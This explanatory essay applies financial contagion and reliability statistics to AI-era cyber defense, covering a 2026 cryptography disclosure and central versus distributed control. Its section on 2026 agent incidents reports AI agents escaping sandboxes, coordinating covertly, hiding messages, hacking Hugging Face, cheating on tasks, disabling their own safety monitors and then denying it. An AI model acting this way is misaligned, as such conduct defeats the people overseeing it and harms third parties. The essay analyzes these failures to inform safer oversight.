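Banks can bring each other down even when they haven't lent to each other, a possibility that the model of Acemoglu and colleagues leaves out. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 90, which leaves equity of 10, and it wants equity to be at least a tenth of its assets. If its assets lose 5 percent of their value, it has assets of 95 and equity of 5. To get back to a tenth, it must sell assets worth 45 and use the money to repay debt. A sale that large pushes prices down further, so every bank with the same assets loses money and may have to sell too.

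Capponi and Weber (2019), in *Systemic Portfolio Diversification*, modeled banks that consider the cost of forced sales when choosing assets. If the banks hold fewer assets in common, each may be more likely to have to sell, but a widespread sell-off becomes less likely. Capponi and Weber also found that society benefits when some banks borrow much more than others, because this gives banks a stronger incentive to hold different assets.

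### Banks and AI defenders

Hospitals and companies that defend themselves against AI attacks face a choice similar to the banks'. Each wants the best available combination of tools, and if they all read the same test results and take the same advice, they may all buy the same combination. Measurements already show that accurate AI models share errors, so even defenders who choose different top models may end up with similar weaknesses. β can therefore rise even when every defender chooses carefully.

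But security tools combine differently from assets. A bank that splits its money equally between two assets earns the average of their returns. A hospital with two security products may be safe as long as either one works, or in danger if either one fails. Suppose that each of two products has an independent 20 percent chance of a flaw that attackers exploit this year, and that a flawed product fails everywhere it is used.

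| What two hospitals do | Each hospital fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses a different product | 20% | 4% |
| Both use both products, and an attacker must get past both | 4% | 4% |
| Both use both products, and a flaw in either lets an attacker in | 36% | 36% |

When the products work as layers, the hospitals become safer and joint failure is no more common than before, so they don't face the banks' dilemma. But when either product can let an attacker in, as when both have full control of every computer, buying the second one makes each hospital less safe and joint failure more common. A regulator applying the lesson from finance would first need to know which kind of product the hospitals are adding.

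Attackers also change these figures because, unlike falling prices, they choose their targets, and they prefer flaws in widely used products. If popularity raised the chance of an exploited flaw from 20 to 30 percent, two layers would fail together 9 percent of the time, more than twice as often as two hospitals with different, less popular products. This gives each hospital a selfish reason to avoid the most popular choice. Wagner (2008) described a similar incentive among investors, who hold different portfolios because they fear having to sell when everyone else is selling. This incentive works only if the people choosing can see the danger, and a hospital may not know which products attackers are studying.

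Mutual aid between hospitals resembles lending between banks. If ten hospitals each have 5 spare beds and one closes, the other nine can take up to 45 of its patients. An attack that closes several hospitals leaves more patients to move and fewer spare beds. However, a full hospital can turn patients away, while a bank can't refuse a loss on a loan it has already made, so aid between hospitals can run out without closing the hospitals that gave it.

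Some aid does not run out. A warning or a software fix is as useful to the thousandth hospital as to the first. Connections between the hospitals' computers can let an attack spread, but defenders can share warnings with everyone while keeping their networks apart. Banks don't have this option, because the same loan spreads both small losses and large ones.

Defenders also have no equivalent of a central bank, which can create money and lend it to many banks within days. No institution can create nurses or experienced security engineers that quickly. The nearest equivalent might be an agency that uses a powerful AI model to repair many systems at once, but defenders who relied on it would all depend on the same agency.

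Defense against attacks has no clear counterpart to a capital requirement, which makes a bank fund part of its assets with its owners' money so that it can absorb losses. A hospital can keep backups and practice working on paper, which serve a similar purpose. But a supervisor can calculate a bank's capital from its accounts, and there is no comparable figure for how large an attack a hospital could survive.

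## Sudden capability jumps that hit every defender at once

Even if hospitals buy different security products, train their staff separately and keep their networks apart, they are all exposed to the same advances in technology. If an advance in AI defeats a common kind of defense, every hospital that relies on that defense becomes vulnerable, whoever supplied it. Such an advance is a capability jump if it comes faster than defenders can adapt.

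### How a jump links separate defenders

Suppose 100 defenders have strengths of 1 to 100, and attackers beat any defender whose strength is at or below their ability. Once attackers start improving, each defender can gain 5 points a month. If the attackers' ability rises from 0 by 5 points a month for a year, it reaches 60, but they beat no one because every defender improves at the same rate. If the same 60 points arrive in one day, attackers beat 60 defenders at once, and the weakest needs twelve months to become safe again.

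Attackers may need time to obtain a new capability, and a defender who adapts before they get it is safe. Defenders can adapt independently of each other, but the date when attackers get the capability is the same for all of them. Suppose each defender has a 10 percent chance of adapting in any month, and attackers are equally likely to need 3 months or 24. After 3 months, 73 percent of defenders are still exposed. After 24 months, 8 percent are. A given defender is therefore exposed about 40 percent of the time. If ten defenders failed independently at that rate, all ten would be exposed about once in 8,600 cases. In this example it happens about once in 47, because each defender is likely to be exposed when attackers get the capability early. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result about shared program failures, with the attackers' date in place of the difficult input.

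### What the AI developers disclosed

Encryption provided a test of this mechanism in late 2026. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key, and lets a program check who signed a message. One common method, RSA, is secure because nobody knows a fast way to find the prime factors of a very large number. Another relies on a problem about points on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer, which computes with the states of quantum particles, could solve both problems, but nobody has built one.

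Governments have therefore been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to resist attacks by such machines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The security of both depends on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) notes that neither result affected systems in use.

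On November 16, Anthropic gave independent cryptographers and the US government drafts of new lattice results that unreleased Claude models had helped produce. Rumors started before Anthropic published the results. On Friday, November 27, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger deployed systems. Two days later, an Anthropic engineer linked to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. People online then guessed that an AI company had broken widely used encryption.

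Anthropic published four papers on November 30. The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure, including versions of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks, but it starts so much higher that the algorithm is far slower at the sizes people use. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2 to the power 16(log₂ n)².

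| Size of the problem, n | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The new attack outperforms earlier attacks only on very large problems. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the relevant size at 256 and gain strength by adding more components of that size. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard.

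Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and other results in its papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but may give attackers fewer openings. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of a well-known conjecture about how long some logic problems take to solve. So at least two AI companies had contributed to advances against the same family of mathematics within a short time.

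### What the government said and withheld

AI companies disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, issued a joint statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. After consulting the companies, the three agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but they asked industry to upgrade quickly.

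The NSA also warned the operators of classified and military networks, calling the discoveries a "significant threat" alongside quantum computing, and told them to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Neither announcement named an algorithm or a company. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the ones Anthropic had just published, and declined to identify the companies behind it.

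Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that companies had received a briefing. Arab News reported that he called the matter a big deal but could not yet give details. He also said that people should assume RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. The NSA's guidance is some evidence against the most alarming reading of that remark. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told operators to remove several methods but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency also suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not be upgraded yet, which would be odd advice if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at every size. It left the lattice standards unchanged, two days after Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in them over the long run.

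Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two December statements answer different questions, though some readers thought they contradicted each other. An attacker who cannot read a message today can store it and decrypt it once the means exist, so information that must stay secret for decades is already at risk. A threat can also be immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years off, without being "immediate and widespread".

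NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, posted a statement on December 3 that named no algorithms and gave no technical details. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the people who knew the undisclosed findings were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, and that most academic cryptographers had stayed silent about them. Outsiders had to choose which systems to fix first without knowing what the danger was.

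### Why cryptographers urged calm

CIRG had the clearest reason for calm, because it had seen Anthropic's results and estimated how much computing the attack required. It expected others to improve the attack, but thought it was unclear whether any improvement would reduce the computing needed to break real systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise judged that the attack needed far more computing than any realistic future machine could provide. But these assessments predate the NSA's warning and cover only the published lattice results, not discoveries that nobody had made public.

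Those who urged calm about the undisclosed discoveries argued that no evidence of a break had appeared. The cryptography researcher Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, said the claim that common elliptic curves were broken remained a hypothesis. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports the same view from other experts, who still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. This argument is weaker, because secrecy would keep evidence from the public whether or not a break existed. The agencies' joint judgment is informed, but nobody outside them can check it.

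A gap usually separates a mathematical advance from a working attack. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening an assumption behind an encryption method does not necessarily break the method, and that cryptographers design their systems expecting to replace them one day. Attackers also have easier routes than breaking encryption. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard all reported attacks through outside service providers in November, and that nobody has publicly linked any of these to weak cryptography.

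CIRG advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards because a much smaller quantum computer would break the old methods. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more hesitant, and the NSA's push surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new (Schneier 2026, *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

If everyone moved to ML-KEM and ML-DSA by the same date, they would replace one shared dependency with another. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids, which combine methods that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both. For example, if there is a 30 percent chance that somebody breaks elliptic curves within some period and an independent 5 percent chance that somebody breaks lattices, a hybrid of the two has a 1.5 percent chance of failing. However, AI that becomes much better at mathematics generally could raise both chances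 together, and July's results already affected two quite different designs. NIST has chosen a backup called HQC that does not use lattices, and CIRG wants more such alternatives even if they run more slowly.

### A dependency that gatekeepers share

Encryption protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi, cars and electricity grids. Even hospitals with different suppliers, staff and software depend on the same few algorithms, because computers can only communicate securely using a method they both support. A practical way to break these algorithms could therefore defeat nearly all defenders. In the beta-factor model, it would be a shared cause of failure that choosing different suppliers would not remove.

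A central control regime would depend on the same algorithms. It would need encryption for its inspectors' reports and for any model weights it moved or stored. If it issued digital permits to AI chips, anyone who could forge signatures could issue their own. When the certificate authority DigiNotar failed, browser makers dropped it and kept the others. If the mathematics behind signatures failed, an attacker could impersonate every authority that used it, and browser makers would have no other authority to rely on.

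The regime could keep its most dangerous model on guarded computers with no outside connection, where encryption matters less, more easily than scattered defenders could. It could also replace the cryptography at a dozen sites faster than thousands of companies could replace theirs. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that thieves could steal code-breaking methods from the AI companies that discover them. A single authority that collected such methods to protect the public would hold the means to defeat everyone's defenses, including its own.

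### Adaptation time and attackers' time

Replacing cryptography takes years. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. They must move the rest by 2035. Many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, so an organization has to update each one separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* adds that owners may have to replace devices that check signatures in hardware. Britain wants large organizations to finish by 2035, and the European Union aims to protect its high-risk systems by the end of 2030.

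Attackers may get an AI model that can find such weaknesses long before organizations finish replacing their cryptography, since Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within a year. If organizations did this work at a steady pace from December 2026 to the end of 2030, they would have finished only about a quarter of it after a year.

That comparison is less alarming because Anthropic's lattice attack needs a quantum computer of impossible size as well as a good model, so the migration deadlines can still be early enough. The NSA did not describe the other discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether those need one too. The deadline for quantum computers may also move. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that on November 23 other researchers published a way to make the known quantum attack on RSA more efficient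 with the help of AI.

Adaptation comes too late to protect information that attackers have already copied. Suppose a hospital must keep each patient's record secret for 20 years and changes its encryption in 2030. If a thief copied its encrypted traffic before the change and learns to break the old encryption in 2040, he can read records from the 2020s that should still be secret, even though the hospital switched ten years before the attack became possible.

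Repairing software flaws takes defenders less time than replacing a cryptographic algorithm, but attackers can also act sooner because they need no quantum computer to use a model like Mythos Preview on a hospital's billing system. A jump in the ability to find flaws exposes even organizations that share no software, because the same model can find a different flaw in each. Defenders must then repair many separate flaws instead of replacing one algorithm. The following table shows the share of the remaining work they must complete each month to be ready when attackers get the model.

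| Months until attackers have the capability | Monthly rate needed to finish 90% | Monthly rate needed to finish 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32% | 54% |
| 12 | 17% | 32% |
| 24 | 9% | 17% |
| 60 | 4% | 7% |

OpenAI's count of accepted repairs, about one for every six possible flaws, covers only the first stage. Every organization that uses the software must then install the repair, and the slowest ones determine how long it takes to reach 99 percent. A flaw that an AI model finds in a day may therefore remain dangerous for most of a year, even when a good repair exists.

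### Jumps as an argument for and against a gatekeeper

Supporters of central control can argue that only a gatekeeper can delay a jump. Anthropic's lattice results came from unreleased models, so the company could choose who saw them, and reviewers had two weeks to check the work. If a thousand organizations had held those models, one of them might have found the same attack and published it immediately, or used a more practical one in secret. Knodel, who does not advocate a central regime, also thinks responsible communication sometimes requires waiting.

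The delay lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose each rival with a comparable model has an independent 5 percent chance of finding the weakness in any month. With one rival, the weakness has a 74 percent chance of staying secret for six months. With ten rivals, the chance is 5 percent. The NSA mentioned disclosures from more than one company, which suggests that several have models capable of such work, though not that they found the same weakness. A gatekeeper that controls all such models can keep a secret much longer than a company that controls one.

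Rivals can also catch up by distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Outsiders can't easily distill a model they have never had access to, so withholding a model slows them more than restricting its answers does.

Supporters of distributed defense can reply that the same jump may defeat the gatekeeper, and that secrecy slows everyone who has to respond. In December, operators received general advice to replace their cryptography, but not the information they needed to replace the weakest part first. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. These results would help defenders choose replacements and would be of comparatively little use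 to attackers.

Wider early access to a model helps defenders adapt faster, but it probably also lets attackers obtain the model sooner. If defenders repair 10 percent of the remaining weaknesses each month, as in the earlier example, and narrow access keeps the model from attackers for 12 months, 28 percent of the weaknesses are still open when attackers get it. If wide access doubles the repair rate to 20 percent, the share still open depends on how soon attackers obtain the model.

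| Months until attackers arrive under wide access | Weaknesses still open |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 12 | 7% |

Wide access is better here if attackers still need at least about 5.7 months, a little under half the original time. Doubling the speed of repair roughly compensates for halving the delay. If defenders are slow because they lack staff or must replace hardware, a better model will hardly speed up repairs, so narrow access is better.

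### Measurements that would decide between them

Testers could measure the size of jumps by running each new model against the same varied set of real systems, under the same conditions, and recording which ones it defeats that its predecessor could not. If each release defeated a few percent more of the systems, defenders would mostly face the gradual case, where improving their defenses separately works. If a single release defeated half of the systems that had survived until then, the case for delaying it would be much stronger. Test results for one program or one type of puzzle would not show how many unrelated defenders fail together.

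Someone would also need to measure the attackers' delay separately for each kind of task, because a freely available model may be a few months behind a restricted one in general ability and much further behind in exploiting flaws, or the reverse. The useful date is when the freely available model first defeats the same systems as the restricted one, with the same tools and budget. AI companies could help by recording when they privately find a serious weakness and when someone else first reports it independently.

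The full distribution of repair times, from the discovery of a flaw to the day the last important organization installs the fix, is more useful than the average. If 90 percent of hospitals are safe within a month and the rest take three years, a six-month delay protects the first group and does almost nothing for the second. Comparing organizations that received a restricted model early with similar ones that did not would show how much early access speeds up repair. Project Glasswing could supply some of the data, but Anthropic chose its members partly for their importance, so they may also be better staffed than the organizations left out.

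For cryptography, the equivalent number is the time an organization needs to replace an algorithm in everything it runs. Few have tried to measure it. NSA's advisory asks operators to start by listing where they use public-key algorithms, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that it stressed the ability to replace an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength. A bank could rehearse by switching some of its systems to the backup method and timing the change. A sudden break would be a serious but limited failure if replacing the algorithm everywhere took weeks, but if it took years, neither a gatekeeper's six-month delay nor six months of early access would give the bank enough time.

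## Learning from frequent small failures and from rare large ones

The earlier formulas treat p, a defender's chance of failing, as fixed. But people investigate failures and change what they do, so defenders who suffer many small breaches may improve faster than an authority that has never had one. This helps prevent catastrophes only if defenders can learn something about large failures from small ones.

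### Trial and error against anticipation

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. Under anticipation, a society tries to predict and prevent harms. Under resilience, people try things, some go wrong, and everyone gets better at recovering. Wildavsky thought resilience usually works better because learning requires mistakes, so a society that allows few trials leaves more of its errors uncorrected.

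He also thought that prevention can weaken people. According to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, he drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations in mild, stable environments kept steadier numbers but were much less able to survive extreme weather than populations used to constant disturbance. A hospital that has never lost its computers may likewise have nobody left who can run a ward on paper. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market advocacy group CEI, adds his argument that safety rules use up money people would otherwise spend on better food, housing and medical care, so a rule should at least save more people than it kills.

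Days after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the accident had refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

But Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a society so precarious, or so convinced that it is, that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Such a society would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. His case for trial and error therefore applies to breaches whose damage stays limited, and not to Bostrom's black ball or a shared failure that ruins every defender at once.

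### What a clean record proves

Supporters of a central regime could answer that an authority with no failures has nothing to learn from. A longer clean record is stronger evidence that the regime is reliable. If the regime fails with probability p each year, the chance of n clean years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest value they would not reject, which is about 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

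After thirty years without a failure, the regime's chance of failing could still be as high as 10 percent a year. The true figure may be far lower, but a regime with a 10 percent annual chance of failing would have about a 4 percent chance of getting through thirty years without one. The center in the earlier comparison had a 0.2 percent chance of failing each year, and confirming that would take about 1,500 years without a failure.

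Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) by asking what an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system should believe. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After thirty years without failure, the chance of getting through the next year is about 97 percent, but the chance of getting through another thirty is only one half. An observer who concludes from a thousand hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million must practically have believed it before the test began. Confidence in a young control regime would likewise come mostly from what people already thought of its design.

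Past success with similar systems gives limited assurance about the next one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n successes in n attempts, the next attempt has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. If three earlier control regimes had all met their goals, a fourth would have an 80 percent chance, assuming it resembled the others. Even an excellent record can end abruptly. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

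Testing many copies of a system shortens the wait for a rare failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing in ten hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give a poor estimate of the rate.

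### What small failures reveal about a shared cause

Separate defenders supply far more evidence about ordinary breaches. In the earlier comparison, each of the 100 defenders has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. If a tenth of that chance comes from a shock that makes them all fail together, observers will probably see four or five separate failures in five years, or 500 defender-years. Five failures would put the individual rate between about 0.3 and 2.3 percent a year, and the estimate improves every year.

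The shock has a 0.1 percent chance of arriving each year, so the chance that it doesn't arrive in five years is 0.999⁵, or 99.5 percent. Having 100 defenders doesn't give observers more chances to see it, because the shock strikes all of them or none. Observers get one chance a year, the same as under a single central regime.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean years needed, one central regime | 100 defenders, separate failures | 100 defenders, joint failure |
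|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 30 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 1% a year | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| 0.1% a year | 3,000 | 30 | 3,000 |

Supporters of distributed defense therefore cannot cite a few years without a joint failure as evidence that β is below the break-even value of 0.11. With these defenders, showing that would take about 2,700 years without one.

Learning also changes the mix of failures that remain. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers first find the faults that show up often, so later repairs improve reliability less. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

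Suppose the 100 defenders learn from their breaches until each one's chance of failing on its own falls from 0.9 percent a year to 0.1 percent. Their expected harm, in the units of the earlier comparison, falls from 1.9 to 1.1. But the chance of losing everything is still 0.1 percent a year, and the shared cause now accounts for half of each defender's remaining failures. As breaches become rare, defenders may also stop paying for protection against a shared failure that has never appeared in their records.

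Some shared causes give warning because they can affect only part of the group. If three hospitals lose their records in one month through the same flaw in a billing system, investigators learn about the flaw and who else uses the system.

### Airliners and nuclear weapons

Commercial aviation is a good example of learning from failure. A passenger's risk of dying on a flight is now well under a tenth of what it was in the 1970s. Airlines operate more than 30 million flights a year, so a single year without a fatal crash would be good evidence that the rate was below about one fatal crash per ten million flights. A crash usually destroys one aircraft, investigators can often recover its recorders, and regulators then make every airline apply the lesson. Although the failures are separate, central authorities spread the lessons, so aviation's record does not support leaving each defender to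 work alone.

Every Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 one crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Airlines kept flying the others until a second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, after which regulators around the world grounded the fleet. Most of the fleet survived because the flaw caused trouble only when an aircraft's sensor failed, and sensors fail at different times. An attacker who found a comparable flaw in hospital software could trigger it on the same day in every hospital that used the software.

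Regulators sometimes accept systems they cannot fully check. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on flight-critical digital electronics, although the authority's head of avionics admitted it could not fully verify the software. Failures of such software are so rare that evidence about them can only come from years of carrying passengers.

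Nuclear weapons are closer to the central regime, since they have few operators and even one failure would be intolerable. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) collects close calls of American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring made the wrong alarm ring at a base in Wisconsin, where pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer stopped them on the runway. In November 1979 a training program that simulated a Soviet attack appeared on live warning screens. The military moved its testing to a separate site, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings.

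There has been no accidental nuclear war in the 77 years since a second country got the bomb, but that record alone does not rule out a risk of 4 percent a year. Near misses provide more data. If a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years and one in fifty would lead to war, the risk is 0.2 percent a year. But nobody can observe what fraction of false alarms would lead to war. If it is one in five, the risk is 2 percent a year, and if it is one in 500, it is 0.02 percent. Sagan also doubted that the organizations handling nuclear weapons learned all they could from near misses, because officials had reasons to hide them or to treat them as proof that the safeguards worked.

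### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents had several small failures before a larger one. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company trained and tested agents on isolated computers, many without internet access. The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it, and others began replying. By late May, some agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both behaviors.

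On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI's technical report says responders traced it to a test of hacking ability, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. By July 4 the agents had crashed the service by overloading it. OpenAI then removed a shared password, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the next day agents got back online through a different flaw and hid their messages in folder names. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its agents were responsible.

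Trial and error failed here even though the early errors were small and staff saw them. OpenAI repaired the particular flaw, as the military did after the 1979 false alarm, but the leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't know that agents were cooperating through a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13, so their outside review doesn't cover the earlier warnings.

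OpenAI learned a good deal afterwards. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating. The company therefore began rewarding agents more widely for admitting that a task is impossible. It put two separate layers of network isolation around risky work and extended monitoring of agents' written reasoning to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it had improved them with hindsight.

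Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that another escape in September showed that the upgrades were insufficient. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that a model escaped a training environment that had no internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI discovered this only afterwards. When training resumed, the company gave its most advanced models no internet access.

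In October the failures extended to the monitors, which had been one of the main remedies. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an agent that switched off alerts meant for the security team after OpenAI staff had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI found several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off and had no satisfying explanation. A capable agent may be able to defeat both isolation and monitoring, even though they look like separate layers.

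In a calmer essay in the Breakthrough Journal, environmental writers compare such episodes to test flights, which push prototypes to extremes so that engineers find the faults before passengers board. They note that the high-profile incidents involved models in training or testing, and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards before the July breach. The comparison fits the July breach, except that the breach affected a third party. It fits October less well, because the agents involved were doing ordinary coding work and one ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already begun to release.

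Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October article in Fortune, lists the Hugging Face attack among more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading developers escaped their confines and attacked outsiders. We can't tell from the count whether developers are learning, since nobody has published how many agents were running. More incidents could mean worse control, more agents or better reporting. The summary also suggests a specific cause. The researcher Brad Knox and two co-authors found that in July's test an agent got the same failing mark for admitting defeat as for being caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by trying to cheat.

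Learning quickly also carries risks. In November Zvi Mowshowitz noted another weekly rise in reported cyber incidents, most of which the victims blamed on AI overloading their systems or on crashes during hurried repairs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that running the system for a long time without trouble seems to be the only way to trust the repair. If every defender installs the same hurried repair on the same day, a fault in it can make them all fail together.

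### Attackers also learn

Attackers can learn as much from a breach as defenders can. The agents that got back online on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board existed. On July 19, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key and the code for using it, both left over from the earlier attacks, and used them to regain control of Artifactory. OpenAI expects criminals to refine such groups of agents and deliberately use them against companies.

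Attackers can also limit what defenders learn. Someone who knows of a flaw that all the defenders share may save it for one large attack instead of using it on one hospital at a time. Small failures would then be missing from the record even though the shared danger was growing.

Large failures may also differ in kind from small ones. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, a personal essay on risk analysis, attributes accidents in well-tested systems to rare and unlucky combinations of events. Practice with the usual failures may be little help in such accidents. A hospital that has recovered from several breaches by sending patients to its neighbors has not learned what to do when the neighbors are down too.

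### Learning without real failures

A central regime can replace some of the missing experience with exercises. Butler and Finelli, though pessimistic about testing in general, calculate that a system handling one input a month needs only 16 days of testing to reach their one in a billion standard, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. An authority that faces one serious attempt at theft a month could hire teams to make many simulated attempts. By the 3/n rule, 300 exercises without a failure would show that it fails in fewer than one attempt in 100. Those exercises would take nearly six years at one a week, and with twelve real attempts a year, the chance of a theft could still be as high as 11 percent a year. Lowering that limit to 0.2 percent would take about 18,000 exercises without a failure.

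Staff could not run that many exercises by hand, but AI agents might be able to, and OpenAI is working toward having its models continuously attack its own systems. The results would apply to real attacks only if the simulated ones resembled them, and the simulated attackers might have the same blind spots as the defenders. An authority can rehearse its response to a theft or an outage, but its officials can hardly rehearse their own corruption, so exercises would provide little evidence about the risk of capture.

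Separate defenders can run exercises to test for failures that their ordinary breaches do not reveal. A hundred hospitals could all disconnect the same security product or billing system on one planned day, with staff ready to restore it, and count how many could still treat patients. They would learn more about that shared dependency from one such day than from decades of separate breaches, although the exercise would not reveal a dependency that nobody had thought to switch off.

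## Splitting authority inside a central regime

An authority can hardly run a drill for its own corruption, but its designers can make corruption harder by preventing any official from acting alone. Under threshold authorization, an action goes ahead only if at least k of n separate parties approve it. For example, if a charity requires two of its four trustees to sign every large check, k is 2 and n is 4.

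Secret sharing applies the same rule to a piece of information, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 42, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a formula that equals 42 at x = 0, such as 42 + 5x + 2x², and gives each person its value at a different point from x = 1 to x = 5. The five values are 49, 60, 75, 94 and 117. The first three people's numbers rise by 11 and then by 15. In a formula of this kind, each rise is larger than the last by a constant amount, here 4, so the rise before 49 must have been 7, and the secret is 42. Any other three people can also work it out, with a little more algebra. Two people cannot, because for every possible secret some formula of this kind fits both their numbers.

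To use a shared key, the holders usually bring their shares together, and whoever controls the computer where they do this gets the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this problem for approvals because each holder signs with a share, and the partial signatures combine into one valid signature without anyone assembling the key. Programs can also run on data that stays split, but far too slowly for the largest AI models. A developer therefore has to decrypt the weights on its own chips, so secret sharing protects only the stored copies.

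### Capture and deadlock

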